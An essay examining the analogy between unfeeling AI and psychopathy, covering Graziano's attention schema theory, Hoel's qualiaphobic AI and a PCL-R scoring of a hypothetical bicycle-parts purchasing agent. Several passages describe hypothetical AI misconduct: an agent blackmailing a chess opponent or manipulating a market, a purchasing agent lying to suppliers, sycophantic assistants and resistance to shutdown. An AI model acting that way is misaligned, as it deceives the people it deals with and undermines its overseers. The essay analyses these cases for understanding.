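# Would an AI without feelings be a psychopath? The analogy and the reply that psychopaths are conscious

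## The claim, and what psychopathy is

Neuroscientists, philosophers and journalists have compared artificial intelligence to psychopathy. The idea is that a machine able to reason but unable to feel would treat people as a psychopath does, reading them accurately, using them where that helped, and showing no remorse. Some of them conclude that engineers ought to give machines consciousness or empathy. Psychopathy is a personality disorder that combines callousness, shallow emotion, lack of remorse and manipulation, often with impulsive antisocial conduct. Many writers on AI use "sociopath" to mean the same thing.

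The idea had reached the headlines by 2018. Nerantzi (2025), in *“All AIs are Psychopaths”?*, lists press examples from that year onwards, including an article that described a program called Norman as the first psychopath AI.

Brendan Dixon, a software architect, made the bluntest version of the claim in a 2020 Mind Matters article, *All AI's Are Psychopaths*. He objects more to AI's lack of understanding than to its lack of feeling. He cites an experiment in which MIT researchers trained deep-learning systems on a simple virtual world of moving objects. The systems answered about 90% of questions such as what colour an object was, but only 10% of questions about cause and effect. Dixon reasons that we sometimes use "psychopath" for a person who cannot grasp what a moral choice involves, and that AI has neither a mind nor a conscience, so "On its own, it is a psychopath." The experiment's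 results are a poor guide to present systems. His picture of the psychopath is also doubtful, because clinicians have long described psychopaths who understand the consequences of their acts.

A philosopher writing in The Conversation in 2024 argued that genuine empathy requires knowing what it is like to have the other person's emotion, and that a machine does not know what it is like to feel anything. The machine can still recognise emotions from faces, voices and words, imitate an empathic response, and so influence people. The philosopher wrote that this resembles "what common sense calls a psychopath", except that the machine's designers set its purposes, whereas a psychopath sets his own.

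Stewart (2024), in *The human biological advantage over AI*, calls the analogy with a human psychopath "helpful". He argues that psychopaths are dangerous because they imitate empathy well enough to win people's trust and can then exploit those people without regret. He thinks a machine's kindness would be equally hollow and would last only as long as its calculations favoured it. He quotes Lo and Ross, who describe a language model as "inherently sociopathic" in its functioning. Stewart holds that real ethical understanding needs a central nervous system, which has to grow and can't be manufactured, so even a conscious machine would lack that understanding. By "conscious" he means aware of itself and of its own agency, which is narrower than having experiences of any kind.

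### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the argument has two premises and two conclusions:

1. The machine has no feelings.
2. Psychopaths lack certain feelings, and because of this they do harm.
3. So the machine will do harm in the same way.
4. So its makers should give it feelings.

None of the three authors above reaches the fourth step. Dixon wants human oversight, the philosopher in The Conversation wants restraint in using empathy-simulating machines for care and psychotherapy, and Stewart thinks that feelings cannot be engineered and that humans should therefore stay in charge. Other writers do reach it, including the neuroscientist Michael Graziano in a 2023 essay. The usual reply to him, that psychopaths are conscious and still do not care, is relevant to that step, as is a proposal to build robots that can be harmed.

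Most people in this debate accept the first premise for present systems, at least provisionally. Nerantzi claims only that there is currently not enough evidence to suggest that AI is conscious or can feel pleasure and pain.

The second premise is about human beings, so clinical evidence can test it. Prison experiments on empathy show which abilities psychopaths have and which they lack. David Lykken used electric shocks to study learning from punishment, and James Blair's theory concerns how a victim's distress can stop an attack. There are also patients who, after brain damage, still knew the rules but no longer followed them.

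The argument depends mostly on the third step, which does not follow from the first two alone. A thermostat has no feelings, yet it is harmless. Lack of feeling leads to harm only in an agent that has the abilities and motives to do harm, and a machine's motives might be nothing like a psychopath's. Scoring an unfeeling machine on each item of a psychopathy checklist tests how many of the traits would carry over. Researchers have also made language models callous by training them or altering their internal activity, and these experiments test whether callous behaviour in a machine has much to do with missing feelings. Steven Byrnes's argument about ruthless optimisers addresses motive.

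That question points to the assumption, left out of the numbered version, that an unfeeling machine would have interests of its own and put them first. The Conversation rejects this assumption in a single sentence. Nerantzi describes both psychopaths and AI agents as rational calculators of their own interest, but she also writes that an AI agent selects actions to reach predefined goals, which it cannot choose or reassess. An agent with such goals is single-minded, and it is selfish only if someone gives it a selfish goal.

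### Psychopathy and how clinicians measure it

The modern description of psychopathy goes back to *The Mask of Sanity* (1941), by the American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley. Until then, doctors had applied the word "psychopathic" to conditions as different as addiction and mood disorder. Cleckley presented detailed histories of his hospital patients and drew up 16 criteria. Some describe the "mask" of charm, good intelligence, and an absence of delusions and nervousness. Others describe the emotional shallowness behind it, such as a lack of remorse and an inability to love. The rest concern conduct, including unreliability and failure to learn from experience or follow any life plan.

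Cleckley's patients stole and forged for trivial stakes and wrecked their own prospects along with other people's. They were mostly nonviolent and were not efficient schemers. Cleckley thought a general flattening of emotion lay behind their behaviour, and he compared it to colour blindness. The patient can use the words for what others feel but has no way to discover that he does not understand them. Cleckley described such a patient as suggesting "a subtly constructed reflex machine" that imitates a human personality, decades before anyone compared machines to psychopaths.

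The Canadian psychologist Robert Hare built on Cleckley's work to produce the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), now the standard instrument. An assessor interviews the person, reads the case files, and scores each of 20 items 0, 1 or 2 according to how well it applies, for a total between 0 and 40 (Hare and Neumann, *Psychopathy*, 2009). Researchers usually class a person as psychopathic at 30 or more, though some European studies use 25. Eighteen of the items fall into two broad factors, each of which divides again.

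| Factor | Facet | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Factor 1, emotional detachment | Interpersonal | glibness and superficial charm; grandiose sense of self-worth; pathological lying; conning and manipulation |
| Factor 1, emotional detachment | Affective | lack of remorse or guilt; shallow affect; callousness and lack of empathy; failure to accept responsibility |
| Factor 2, antisocial behaviour | Lifestyle | need for stimulation; parasitic lifestyle; lack of realistic long-term goals; impulsivity; irresponsibility |
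| Factor 2, antisocial behaviour | Antisocial | poor behavioural controls; early behavioural problems; juvenile delinquency; revocation of conditional release; criminal versatility |

The remaining two items, promiscuous sexual behaviour and many short-term marital relationships, count towards the total but belong to neither factor.

The label "psychopath" covers a good deal besides missing emotion, which matters for any comparison with machines. The eight items of Factor 1 yield at most 16 points, so charm and coldness alone leave a person far short of 30. The four affective items, which come closest to "having no feelings", yield at most 8. In principle, someone could score zero on all four and still reach 32, though this would be rare because the factors correlate strongly.

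Hare and Neumann argue that the typical psychopath scores high on both factors, and that the combination raises the risk of violence. They cite research in which Factor 2 predicted violence less well among people who scored low on Factor 1. They also reject a 13-item version proposed by other researchers, who left out the antisocial items because they don't consider antisocial conduct part of the personality itself. Nerantzi, by contrast, bases the analogy with AI on the "subclinical" psychopath, who has a very high Factor 1 and only a mildly raised Factor 2. Such a person is cold and strategic, holds down a job, stays out of prison, and resembles the purely self-interested agent of economic theory.

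Her choice makes the analogy to a goal-directed machine more plausible, but it weakens the support for the second premise, because much of the evidence that psychopaths are violent comes from offenders who are impulsive as well as cold. Cold, controlled psychopaths do a different kind of harm. *Psychopathy is a neglected public health problem* (2026) cites evidence that psychopathic traits predict abusive treatment of subordinates and lower job satisfaction among colleagues.

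Psychopathy is also distinct from antisocial personality disorder, the diagnosis in the American psychiatric manual most often confused with it. In 1980 the manual's third edition renamed psychopathy and defined it by persistent rule-breaking, such as lying, stealing and truancy, because its editors thought clinicians could agree on behaviour more reliably than on personality. Hare objected in *Psychopathy and Antisocial Personality Disorder* (Psychiatric Times, 1996) that the new category included people with completely different personalities and motives. Most psychopaths meet its criteria, but they are a minority of the people who do. He added that psychopaths performed differently on laboratory tests of emotional and verbal processing, a difference mostly linked to Factor 1, whereas people with the antisocial diagnosis performed much like everyone else. This finding is more relevant to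 the analogy with AI, since a long criminal record alone doesn't indicate missing emotion.

Estimates of how common psychopathy is depend heavily on the instrument. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) pooled 15 studies with 11,497 adults and found a prevalence of 4.5%. The figure was 1.2% (confidence interval 0 to 3.7%) in studies that used the PCL-R or one of its versions, and 5.4% in the others, which mostly used self-report questionnaires. The same paper puts prevalence among prisoners at 15–25% of men and 10–12% of women. Psychopaths appear to commit a disproportionate share of violence. In British research cited in *Psychopathy is a neglected public health problem*, they made up 0.7% of the population and accounted for 17.5% of violent incidents over five years. When a psychopathy score counts past antisocial conduct,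 part of this association follows from the definition.

All these percentages depend on where researchers set the cut-off on a continuous scale. Hare's 1996 figures put the average PCL-R score at about 22 for offenders and 5 for non-criminals. No gap in the scores separates psychopaths from everyone else. *Facets of Psychopathy, Intelligence, and Aggressive Antisocial Behaviors in Young Violent Offenders* classed 15.2% of the young men in its sample as psychopathic at a cut-off of 25, and 4.2% at a cut-off of 30. Most specialists therefore treat psychopathy as a matter of degree. People with the same total score can also differ widely, from Cleckley's affable drifter to the hostile, predatory offender of the prison literature. So a comparison between a machine and a psychopath is incomplete unless it specifies which traits are meant, and how much of each.

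### Consciousness, sentience, emotion and empathy

"Feelings", in the first premise, is just as loose. Suppose that Anna shuts her finger in a kitchen drawer while Ben stands beside her.

Anna is conscious if she has any experience at all, even if she only sees the drawer and hears it close. She is also sentient, because some of her experiences feel good or bad, such as the pain in her finger. A being that saw and heard the drawer but never felt anything pleasant or unpleasant would be conscious without being sentient.

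Anna then becomes afraid that the finger is broken, which is an emotion. Psychologists commonly divide an emotion into components, which Nerantzi illustrates with a hiker who meets a bear. Anna judges the injury to be serious, her heart speeds up, the fear feels unpleasant, her expression changes, she wants to run for help, and her attention narrows to the finger. Only the unpleasantness is a feeling in the strict sense. A machine could have working counterparts of the judgement, the narrowed attention and the urge to act, so we can't tell from its lack of feelings which of these functions it lacks.

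Ben uses cognitive empathy when he works out that Anna is in pain and fears a fracture. He has affective empathy when he winces and feels some distress himself. The Conversation adds two conditions: his distress must suit Anna's situation better than his own, and he must be aware that it is about her. A toddler who starts crying because Anna is crying has only caught the feeling, which psychologists call emotional contagion. Many accounts of empathy also include a motive to help, which is separate from understanding her pain or feeling distress at it. Ben may fetch some ice, or he may find her pain so disagreeable that he leaves the room.

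If Ben has marked psychopathic traits, then on the usual account he still works out what Anna feels and could comfort her convincingly if he wanted something from her, but he feels little or no matching distress. He is conscious throughout, and the drawer would hurt him too, though perhaps less than it hurts her. Stewart and Nerantzi both cite a 2016 study that linked callousness with a higher tolerance of pain. A chatbot that read Anna's message about the accident could also identify her fear and answer kindly. If the first premise is true, the chatbot has no experience of any kind, so it feels no pain, no fear and no distress on Anna's behalf, whereas Ben lacks only the last of these.

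## Graziano's 2023 essay and the reply that psychopaths are conscious

Michael Graziano, a neuroscientist at Princeton University, published "Without Consciousness, AIs Will Be Sociopaths" in The Wall Street Journal in January 2023, a few weeks after ChatGPT came out. He takes the fourth step of the argument and wants machines to be conscious. The usual reply is that some people, such as Ben, are conscious but callous.

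In passages that the news site Futurism quoted, Graziano describes consciousness as "part of the tool kit that evolution gave us" to make us empathetic and prosocial (inclined to help and cooperate). Without it, he writes, "we would necessarily be sociopaths". He considered the chatbots of the time "essentially toys", a description that soon became outdated. He saw the danger in future sociopathic machines that could make consequential decisions, and he thought a crisis might come "in a year or five years".

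Graziano also proposed a test for whether a machine is conscious. In the ordinary Turing test, a human judge exchanges messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. Graziano makes the machine the judge. He reasons that if it can tell humans from other computers, it understands how conscious minds interact. But a program could tell them apart by typing errors or reply speed without understanding minds at all. A psychopath would presumably pass too, so passing would be little evidence of how a machine would treat people.

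According to AE Studio's *What's Consciousness?*, the essay came partly from the company's collaboration with Graziano. AE Studio also works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. In *The Neglected Approaches Approach*, it lists the attention schema, the central idea of Graziano's theory, among the brain mechanisms for prosocial behaviour that researchers might copy.

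### The attention schema theory

Graziano explained the theory to engineers in *The Attention Schema Theory* (2017). He begins with the body schema, a simplified model of the body that the brain keeps up to date and uses to control movement. If you hold an apple with your eyes shut, you can say where your hand is because the model includes its position. The model leaves out tendons and muscle fibres because the brain can move an arm without those details.

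He proposes that the brain keeps a similar model of its own attention, the attention schema, and he calls consciousness "a cartoon sketch of attention". By attention he means a competition among signals in the brain, in which the winner gets deeper processing and more influence on memory and behaviour. If the sight of the apple wins, the schema represents you as having some kind of hold on the apple but leaves out the neurons and signal strengths. If someone asks about your mental relation to the apple, you answer from this model and report a non-physical grasp of the apple that you call awareness.

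Graziano and Webb argued in *The attention schema theory* (2015) that the sketch is useful because the brain controls attention better when it has a simple model of it. Graziano cites experiments in which people attended to something on a screen without being aware of it. Their attention was less stable and adapted less well than usual. He reads this as support for the theory, though he adds that it needs more experiments.

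The argument about sociopaths rests on a second, social use. To predict whether Frank will eat a sandwich, you need to know whether he has noticed it. Graziano thinks you represent Frank's attention in the same simplified form as your own. He cites as evidence the brain area where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. Damage there can leave a patient unaware of everything on one side, and the same area is active when people think about what others believe or feel. He acknowledges that scientists still understand this area poorly. He concludes from the social use that the ability to attribute consciousness to oneself and others is "the root of empathy", and that "Without that capacity, our computers are sociopaths."

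Graziano therefore uses "consciousness" in an unusual sense. He says that his theory "emphatically does not explain" how we have subjective experience. It explains why a brain claims to have experience and cannot tell that the claim comes from a simplified model. A machine with the right model would be conscious in his sense, but it might still have no feelings. Someone who thinks that experience is something more than such a model could accept his whole account of how to build the machine and still doubt that it felt anything.

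He has since tested part of the theory on small neural networks. In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), Farrell, Ziman and Graziano trained networks to sort pictures, such as golf balls from garbage trucks. They gave some of the networks an attention schema by also training them to predict their own attention, a task that carried 5% of the weight in training. They then recorded each network's attention patterns, scrambled half of them, and trained other networks to tell the originals from the scrambled ones. Networks with an attention schema were better at judging the patterns, and their own patterns were easier for other networks to judge. A further experiment ruled out the explanation that added complexity had improved performance in general. In the last experiment, two agents had to predict each other to paint a scene together, and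 they did better with attention schemas.

These results support the idea that learning to model oneself helps in modelling others, but they are weaker evidence about care. The two painters shared a task and neither stood to gain from the other's failure, so the experiment measured coordination. Predicting a partner's attention is an ability that would also help an agent beat an opponent. The networks also became easier to read, which may matter more for safety if it extends to human supervisors, because they could more easily check what such a machine was attending to.

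### What the conscious-but-callous reply refutes

The reply that psychopaths are conscious is a counterexample to the claim that consciousness is sufficient for care. That claim means that every conscious being cares about others, so one conscious person who does not care refutes it. The reply does not refute the claim that consciousness is necessary for care, which means that every being that cares is conscious. Only an unconscious being that cared would refute that, and psychopaths are conscious.

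| | Cares about others | Does not care about others |
|---|---|---|
| **Conscious** | Known cases: most people | Known cases: people with marked callous traits. Probable cases: many solitary animals |
| **Not conscious** | No agreed case. Disputed: social insects, language models that behave kindly | Known cases: thermostats, pocket calculators. Disputed: language models that behave callously |

In his sentence about evolution, Graziano writes that humans without consciousness would be sociopaths. This claim makes consciousness necessary for avoiding sociopathy, so it is compatible with the existence of conscious sociopaths. His practical advice, however, needs a stronger claim. If consciousness is only one of several things that care requires, a conscious machine without the others would belong in the psychopath's cell of the table.

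Whether anything belongs in the lower left cell depends on what "care" means. If caring includes feeling concern, the claim of necessity is true by definition, but it does not help us predict how an unfeeling machine would act. If caring means reliably giving weight to others' welfare when choosing what to do, an unconscious being might care. Worker ants feed and defend their colony at great risk to themselves. Hoel (2026), in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, suggests that the hive as a whole may well be a non-conscious intelligence. If the individual ants have no experience either, they are candidates for the cell. Graziano would probably hesitate to put them there. He told Nesterak, in the interview *Rethinking Consciousness*, that insects have some form of attention, and that something like an attention schema may exist in almost all animals with complex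 nervous systems.

Language models are hard to place because both their row and their column are uncertain. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *AI and Consciousness* that society will have to decide how to treat AI systems before it has adequate grounds for deciding. One method estimates the chance that a system is conscious by combining the results of many theories. Hoel reports that the latest version of this method gives answers from 1% to 80%, depending on the assumptions.

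Hoel draws the opposite conclusion from Graziano's. He wants engineers to build "qualiaphobic" AI, meaning networks designed so that no plausible theory of consciousness could apply to them. He argues that a machine that knew it was not conscious would have no self-centred moral reason to resist being shut down, and would know that humans were the ones whose welfare counted. Hoel accepts that other safety problems would remain, including undetectable deception.

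Psychopaths are a problem for Hoel's proposal too. A psychopath can know that his victim is conscious and that he ought to stop, and still carry on. Hoel's machine would have correct beliefs about who matters morally, but those beliefs would restrain it only if it already acted on moral reasons. It would lose one possible excuse for putting machines first, but would still need a motive for putting people first.

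### Whether psychopaths attribute awareness to others

Graziano anticipated the objection in his 2017 paper. He wrote that human sociopaths are "evidently conscious", since they attribute consciousness to themselves, but that they have trouble attributing it to others. They may know intellectually that other people have minds, but they seem not to perceive this automatically, so, in his words, "Other people are mechanical objects to them." In his terms, half of the attention schema's range is faulty. He wants machines to attribute consciousness both to themselves and to others. A critic of this version has to show that psychopaths do both.

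Psychopaths appear to attribute awareness to other people. "Conning and manipulation" is an item on the PCL-R, and it is hard to con someone without keeping track of what they know. A man selling a car with a failing gearbox, for example, has to watch whether the buyer has heard the noise. By Graziano's own account of Frank and the sandwich, keeping track of what a person has noticed means attributing awareness to them. A seller who saw the buyer as a mechanical object would have no reason to cover the noise with a cough.

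Graziano can appeal to the word "automatic". Perhaps the seller works out what the buyer has noticed only because there is money in it, whereas most people do this without trying. Prison experiments on empathy bear on whether psychopaths differ in this way. Even if they do, it is unclear why constant, effortless awareness of other minds should produce concern for them, since a good poker player watches where everyone at the table is looking all evening in order to take their money.

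The theory also has an internal difficulty. A review, *Theoretical Models of Consciousness*, describes an earlier paper in which Graziano and Sabine Kastner held that the same machinery computes other people's awareness and our own. If so, it is surprising that a fault could damage the perception of other people's awareness but spare one's own. The 2017 paper partly allows for this, because it describes the brain areas involved as overlapping only in part. But if a person can lose one ability and keep the other, a machine could also have one without the other, and engineers could not assume that a machine that modelled itself would model others equally well.

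### Feeling for others

A defender of Graziano might drop the broad word "consciousness" and say instead that psychopaths lack feeling for others. This answer fits the affective items on Hare's checklist better, but it concedes a good deal to the critics. Consciousness becomes at most a precondition, and engineers would have to build affective empathy.

Graziano's more recent views fit awkwardly with the concession. In a later PRISM podcast episode, *Michael Graziano*, he argues that we are building sociopathic machines and that conscious AI is a safer bet than "zombie AI", which would act intelligently without being conscious. According to the podcast Future Around & Find Out, Daniel Hulme, who runs the AI consciousness company Conscium, takes the same view of a future superintelligence. Graziano hopes that the ability to model itself and other minds could make AI cooperative rather than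 merely compliant, as it is now. He also thinks that present language models almost certainly have no genuine emotions, because they lack an autonomic nervous system, which controls functions such as heart rate and sweating.

If those views are right, a language model with an attention schema but no body would attribute awareness to itself and to the people it talked to, but it would have no emotions. That is close to the usual description of a psychopath, except that a psychopath has some emotions. A defender of Graziano's argument who thinks a machine must feel for others therefore needs to add something more, and some proposals try to do this by giving machines a vulnerable body. Alternatively, the defender could say that a machine needs only a strong tendency to relieve other people's distress, whether or not it feels anything, but then consciousness would not be necessary for the behaviour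 that Graziano wants.

### Whether consciousness makes care more likely

Another defence is that consciousness might make care more likely without guaranteeing it, just as smoking causes lung cancer although most smokers never get it. The PCL-R studies pooled by Sanz-García and colleagues suggest that about 99% of adults are not psychopaths. Not being a psychopath is a low standard of care, since ordinary people are indifferent to many strangers, but the defender can reasonably say that psychopaths are the exception.

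The trouble is that the claim compares two probabilities:

P(care | conscious) > P(care | not conscious)

The 99% figure applies only to the left-hand side, and only for humans. Estimating the right-hand side would require a group of beings that were like humans in every way except that they were not conscious, and no such group exists. Thermostats are not conscious and don't care about anyone, but they also lack memory, language, parents and nearly everything else that might explain why people care.

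Those other differences are also the reason to doubt that the statistic applies to machines. Humans descend from animals that fed their young for years and lived in groups. Each of us was once helpless, grew up among people who rewarded kindness and punished cruelty, and still depends on the goodwill of others. Any of this could explain why most people care about others, and consciousness might contribute a great deal or very little. An engineer who gave a machine an attention schema would reproduce only one of these many possible causes.

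Other animals offer a rough check, if Graziano is right that awareness is widespread among them. He told Nesterak that turtles have attention, and that dogs, cats and probably birds have their own kinds of consciousness. A sea turtle buries her eggs on a beach and never returns, while many birds feed their chicks until they can fly. If both are conscious, the difference in care must come from something other than consciousness, most obviously how each species reproduces. A sample of all conscious animals would therefore give a much lower figure than 99%, and it isn't obvious that a machine has more in common with humans than with turtles. Graziano could answer that turtles lack the social half of the attention schema, since he thinks the ability to recognise awareness in others evolved slowly. But the car seller has that ability and uses it to cheat.

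Language models may be a special case, because they learn from human writing, and most people who have written about their inner lives were not psychopaths. A model that described itself as conscious might therefore also pick up ordinary human attitudes. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) reports something like this. The researchers used steering, which strengthens or weakens patterns in a model's internal activity while it runs, to push a model towards claiming consciousness. The model then more readily attributed minds to other things, and gave more human-like answers to questions about religion, moral values, hope and well-being from the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion poll.

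Graziano's theory predicts the first effect, because it ties the awareness we attribute to ourselves to the awareness we attribute to others. It fits less well with the finding that the model's capacity for social reasoning was largely separate from its internal representation of consciousness, because Graziano regards consciousness as the foundation of social intelligence. The survey also recorded only the model's answers, and a psychopath could give humane answers. Hoel warns that surprising findings about how language models work often fail to replicate on newer models. Even if a model says it is conscious under steering, it may not have what Graziano means by consciousness. According to PRISM's summary of his views, current language models have some of the components but lack the stable, automatic self-models that people have.

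## Scoring an unfeeling machine on the psychopathy checklist

A more modest version of the analogy is only that AI agents and psychopaths share certain traits, whether or not the agents are conscious. Nerantzi, a legal scholar at the European University Institute, defends this version most carefully. She accepts that the comparison is not literal, since AI agents are artefacts, are not known to be conscious, and do not govern themselves as people do. But she argues that AI agents, like psychopaths, lack moral emotions and are instrumentally rational.

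### The two shared properties

Nerantzi uses "moral emotions" to mean emotions linked to the welfare of other people or of society. Her examples include guilt, shame, love, compassion, and the anger and disgust we feel towards wrongdoers. She thinks these emotions affect conduct as well as judgement. A person who feels compassion is more likely to help, and someone who expects to feel guilty about an act is less likely to do it.

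Her evidence about psychopaths includes experiments in which they treated moral rules as mere conventions. She also quotes Jack Henry Abbott, a diagnosed psychopath with a long criminal record, who wrote that he knew many emotions only "through words, reading, and in my immature imagination". A language model also learns about emotions from words, which helps explain why his remark appeals to people who write about AI.

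An agent is instrumentally rational if it can find suitable means to its ends. Psychopaths meet this condition because they are not delusional and know what they are doing. The AI agents Nerantzi has in mind follow what Russell and Norvig's textbook describes as the standard approach, in which engineers assign a goal and the agent chooses the actions it expects will best achieve it. Her examples of the danger are an agent that blackmails its opponent to win at chess and one that manipulates a market to raise profits. Both have found an effective means to their goal and have no guilt or compassion to deter them from using it.

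Nerantzi limits the analogy to certain AIs and certain psychopaths. She excludes simple programs, such as one that only sorts photographs, and considers only the controlled, "subclinical" psychopath. Abbott is an odd example of that type because he had a string of convictions.

Nerantzi uses the analogy mainly to raise a question about criminal responsibility. Courts hold psychopaths responsible for their crimes, while most legal scholars think that an AI agent cannot be responsible, partly because it has no moral emotions. She argues that we should apply the same standard to both. Either the lack of moral emotions is a reason to excuse psychopaths too, or it is not enough on its own to rule out holding a machine responsible. She does not choose between these options.

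### Twenty items for a machine that buys bicycle parts

Suppose a bicycle manufacturer uses an AI agent to buy parts. The agent writes to suppliers, compares their prices, negotiates, and remembers earlier deals. Its goal is to get the parts on time as cheaply as possible, and we assume it has no feelings. How would it score on the PCL-R?

Scoring a machine on the PCL-R is only an illustration, because the test is not valid for machines. The publisher's page, MHS's *Hare PCL-R*, specifies people aged 18 and over, and the cut-offs come from research on humans. Still, going through the items shows how much of the checklist follows from having no feelings.

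| What the item requires | Items | Points from lack of feeling alone | Highest possible for this agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that a feeling is missing | lack of remorse or guilt; shallow affect; callousness and lack of empathy | 6 | 6 |
| Conduct that may or may not occur | superficial charm; pathological lying; conning and manipulation; failure to accept responsibility; irresponsibility; lack of realistic long-term goals | 0 | 12 |
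| Drives or self-regard | grandiose sense of self-worth; need for stimulation; impulsivity; poor behavioural controls | 0 | 8 |
| A human life history | parasitic lifestyle; early behavioural problems; juvenile delinquency; revocation of conditional release; criminal versatility; promiscuous sexual behaviour; many short-term marital relationships | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **20 items** | **6** | **26** |

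**Missing feelings.** Suppose the agent delays a payment and a small saddle-maker goes bankrupt. The agent feels no remorse, so it scores 2 for lack of remorse or guilt. It also scores 2 each for shallow affect and for callousness and lack of empathy, for a total of 6 points. This total is on the high side, because an assessor has to infer remorse from what someone says and does. If the agent apologised and arranged compensation, an assessor who did not know it was a machine might give it fewer points.

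The agent might falsely tell a supplier that a rival has offered a lower price, or blame the supplier for the agent's own mistake. It has no guilt to stop it, but whether it does either depends on its goal, its training, the rules it has to follow, and whether lying works. If it needs the same supplier every month, a lie that is discovered could cost the manufacturer more than it saves. Failure to accept responsibility is one of the checklist's four affective items, but an agent with no feelings could still record its errors and report them promptly, and would then score 0 on that item. Its score on the item about long-term goals depends on what its makers have asked it to do.

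Of these items, a present-day chatbot is most likely to show charm. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (Fabes, Martin and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Sharma and colleagues, who found that five AI assistants all tended to tell users what they already believed. They traced this partly to training on human ratings, because raters sometimes preferred a persuasive answer that confirmed their beliefs to an accurate one. An assessor might well call such a chatbot glib. But a psychopath usually charms people to get something from them, whereas the chatbot may flatter users only because its training rewarded flattery.

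**Drives and self-regard.** Grandiosity requires an inflated opinion of oneself, and a need for stimulation requires something like boredom. The purchasing agent can wait three weeks for a reply without getting restless. Poor behavioural controls, in the checklist's sense, mostly means a short temper, which the agent also lacks. Engineers could build counterparts of some of these traits. For example, they could make a program seek novelty by rewarding it during training for reaching unfamiliar situations. But they would have to add that drive, because a lack of feelings does not produce it.

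Some of the life-history items don't apply to the agent because it has never been a child, married or been released on parole. An assessor could hardly score it for a parasitic lifestyle just because its manufacturer pays for its electricity. Criminal versatility normally means a record of several types of offence. An AI agent could break several kinds of law, but the item is meant for someone the police can charge.

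Some items could go in a different row, such as impulsivity, which could count as conduct if the agent often acted before checking the facts. Moving it would not change the 6 points that come from missing feelings. The usual cut-off for psychopathy is 30, and 6 is close to the average of about 5 that Hare reported for people without criminal records. Those people mostly score single points on scattered items, whereas the agent scores the maximum of 2 on three items and 0 on the other seventeen.

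### Whether the total is fair to the analogy

A defender of the analogy could object that the agent never had a chance to score on the seven life-history items. Without those items, the agent scores 6 out of a possible 26, equivalent to about 9 out of 40, which is still far below the cut-off.

A better objection is that some items matter more than others. Verschuere and te Kaat (2020), in *What Are the Core Features of Psychopathy?*, asked 57 forensic mental health professionals to rank the 20 items by their importance to psychopathy. The agent has three of the top five: callousness and lack of empathy, which came first, lack of remorse, which came third, and shallow affect, which came fifth. The other two were manipulation and superficial charm. The ranking also agreed well with statistical measures of how strongly each item is associated with the rest of the checklist in offenders.

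Verschuere and te Kaat suggest that a revised checklist might give more weight to the core items. If we set each item's weight at 21 minus its average rank in their results, an item that everyone ranked first would get a weight of 20 and one that everyone ranked last would get 1. The agent's three items then have about 23% of the total weight, and its score rises from 6 to about 9 out of 40. A steeper weighting would raise it further, and someone who thinks psychopathy is simply a lack of empathy could give those three items all the weight. But then calling the machine a psychopath would only mean that it has no feelings, and would not help us predict what it will do.

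The most central traits may also not be the same everywhere. The British Psychological Society describes a study of how the checklist's items are connected in three groups of offenders. Callousness and lack of empathy was the most central item in both American groups. In the Dutch group it was fairly central, but parasitic lifestyle and irresponsibility were more central. Lacking feelings would not by itself give the purchasing agent either of those two traits.

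Nerantzi could reply that her subclinical psychopath needs only a very high score on Factor 1, not a total of 30. The agent gets 6 of that factor's 16 points from missing feelings. If it also charmed, lied to and manipulated its suppliers, and refused to accept blame, it would reach 14. That would make the comparison much better, but 8 of the 14 points would come from conduct.

This makes the second of her shared properties, instrumental rationality, very important. Nerantzi expects an agent without moral emotions to manipulate people when that serves its goal, which is reasonable if manipulation works and nothing else counts against it. Even if we were certain that the purchasing agent had no feelings, we would need to know how the manufacturer measures success, whether anyone checks the agent's messages, and whether its training has made it avoid lying.

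### Boldness, meanness and disinhibition

The checklist may also be a poor test because it gives so much weight to crime. In *Triarchic conceptualization of psychopathy*, Patrick, Fowles and Krueger (2009) proposed a model that does not depend on a criminal record and divides psychopathy into the traits of boldness, meanness and disinhibition. *Investigating the Validity Evidence of the Swedish TriPM in High Security Prisoners* describes this model as an attempt to bridge competing accounts of the disorder.

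*Dissociable Effects of Psychopathic Traits on Executive Functioning* describes meanness as including a lack of empathy, callousness and emotional detachment. The purchasing agent has these simply because it has no feelings. But meanness also includes exploiting people, seeking excitement, rebelling, attacking others for gain, and feeling powerful through cruelty. Exploiting people might serve the agent's goal of low prices, but being cruel to feel powerful would not, and the agent cannot feel powerful anyway.

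The triarchic model adds most to the comparison by including boldness, which covers courage, self-confidence, social dominance and calm under stress. *Evaluating the validity of brief prototype‐based informant ratings of triarchic psychopathy traits* links boldness to weaker bodily reactions to threats. If a supplier threatened to sue, the agent would feel no fear and could reply in the same even tone as before. It would therefore seem bold in one respect, but this would not be reflected in its PCL-R score because the checklist does not explicitly assess fearlessness or boldness, as Verschuere and te Kaat point out.

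A machine without fear need not take risks. The manufacturer could forbid the agent to sign any contract worth more than £500 without approval, which would make it more cautious than most human buyers. Lacking fear would also not be enough to make it socially dominant or persuasive. Specialists disagree about whether boldness is part of psychopathy, so the agent's calm is weak evidence for the analogy.

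Disinhibition involves poor planning, weak impulse control, low tolerance of frustration, angry aggression, and a vulnerability to drug and alcohol problems. The agent scores low on most of these because, without feelings, it cannot lose its temper or drink to cheer itself up. A badly designed agent might still plan poorly or act too soon, but that would be a fault in its reasoning.

Under the triarchic model, the agent has some traits of meanness, something that looks like part of boldness, and little disinhibition. This is fairly close to Nerantzi's cold, controlled psychopath, so the model supports her analogy better than the PCL-R does. However, the agent still lacks most of the motives that are part of meanness.

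In people, psychopathic traits tend to occur together. *As Far as the Eye Can See* measured the three triarchic traits in about 100 people with a 58-item questionnaire. Meanness had a correlation of 0.43 with boldness and 0.53 with disinhibition, while boldness and disinhibition had no significant correlation with each other. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 a perfect one.) If you learned that one of these people was mean, you would have some reason to expect poor self-control too. *The Relation Between Psychopathy and Sexual Aggression* notes doubts about how well the questionnaire's items fit the three traits, but few specialists would deny that callousness and antisocial conduct often occur together.

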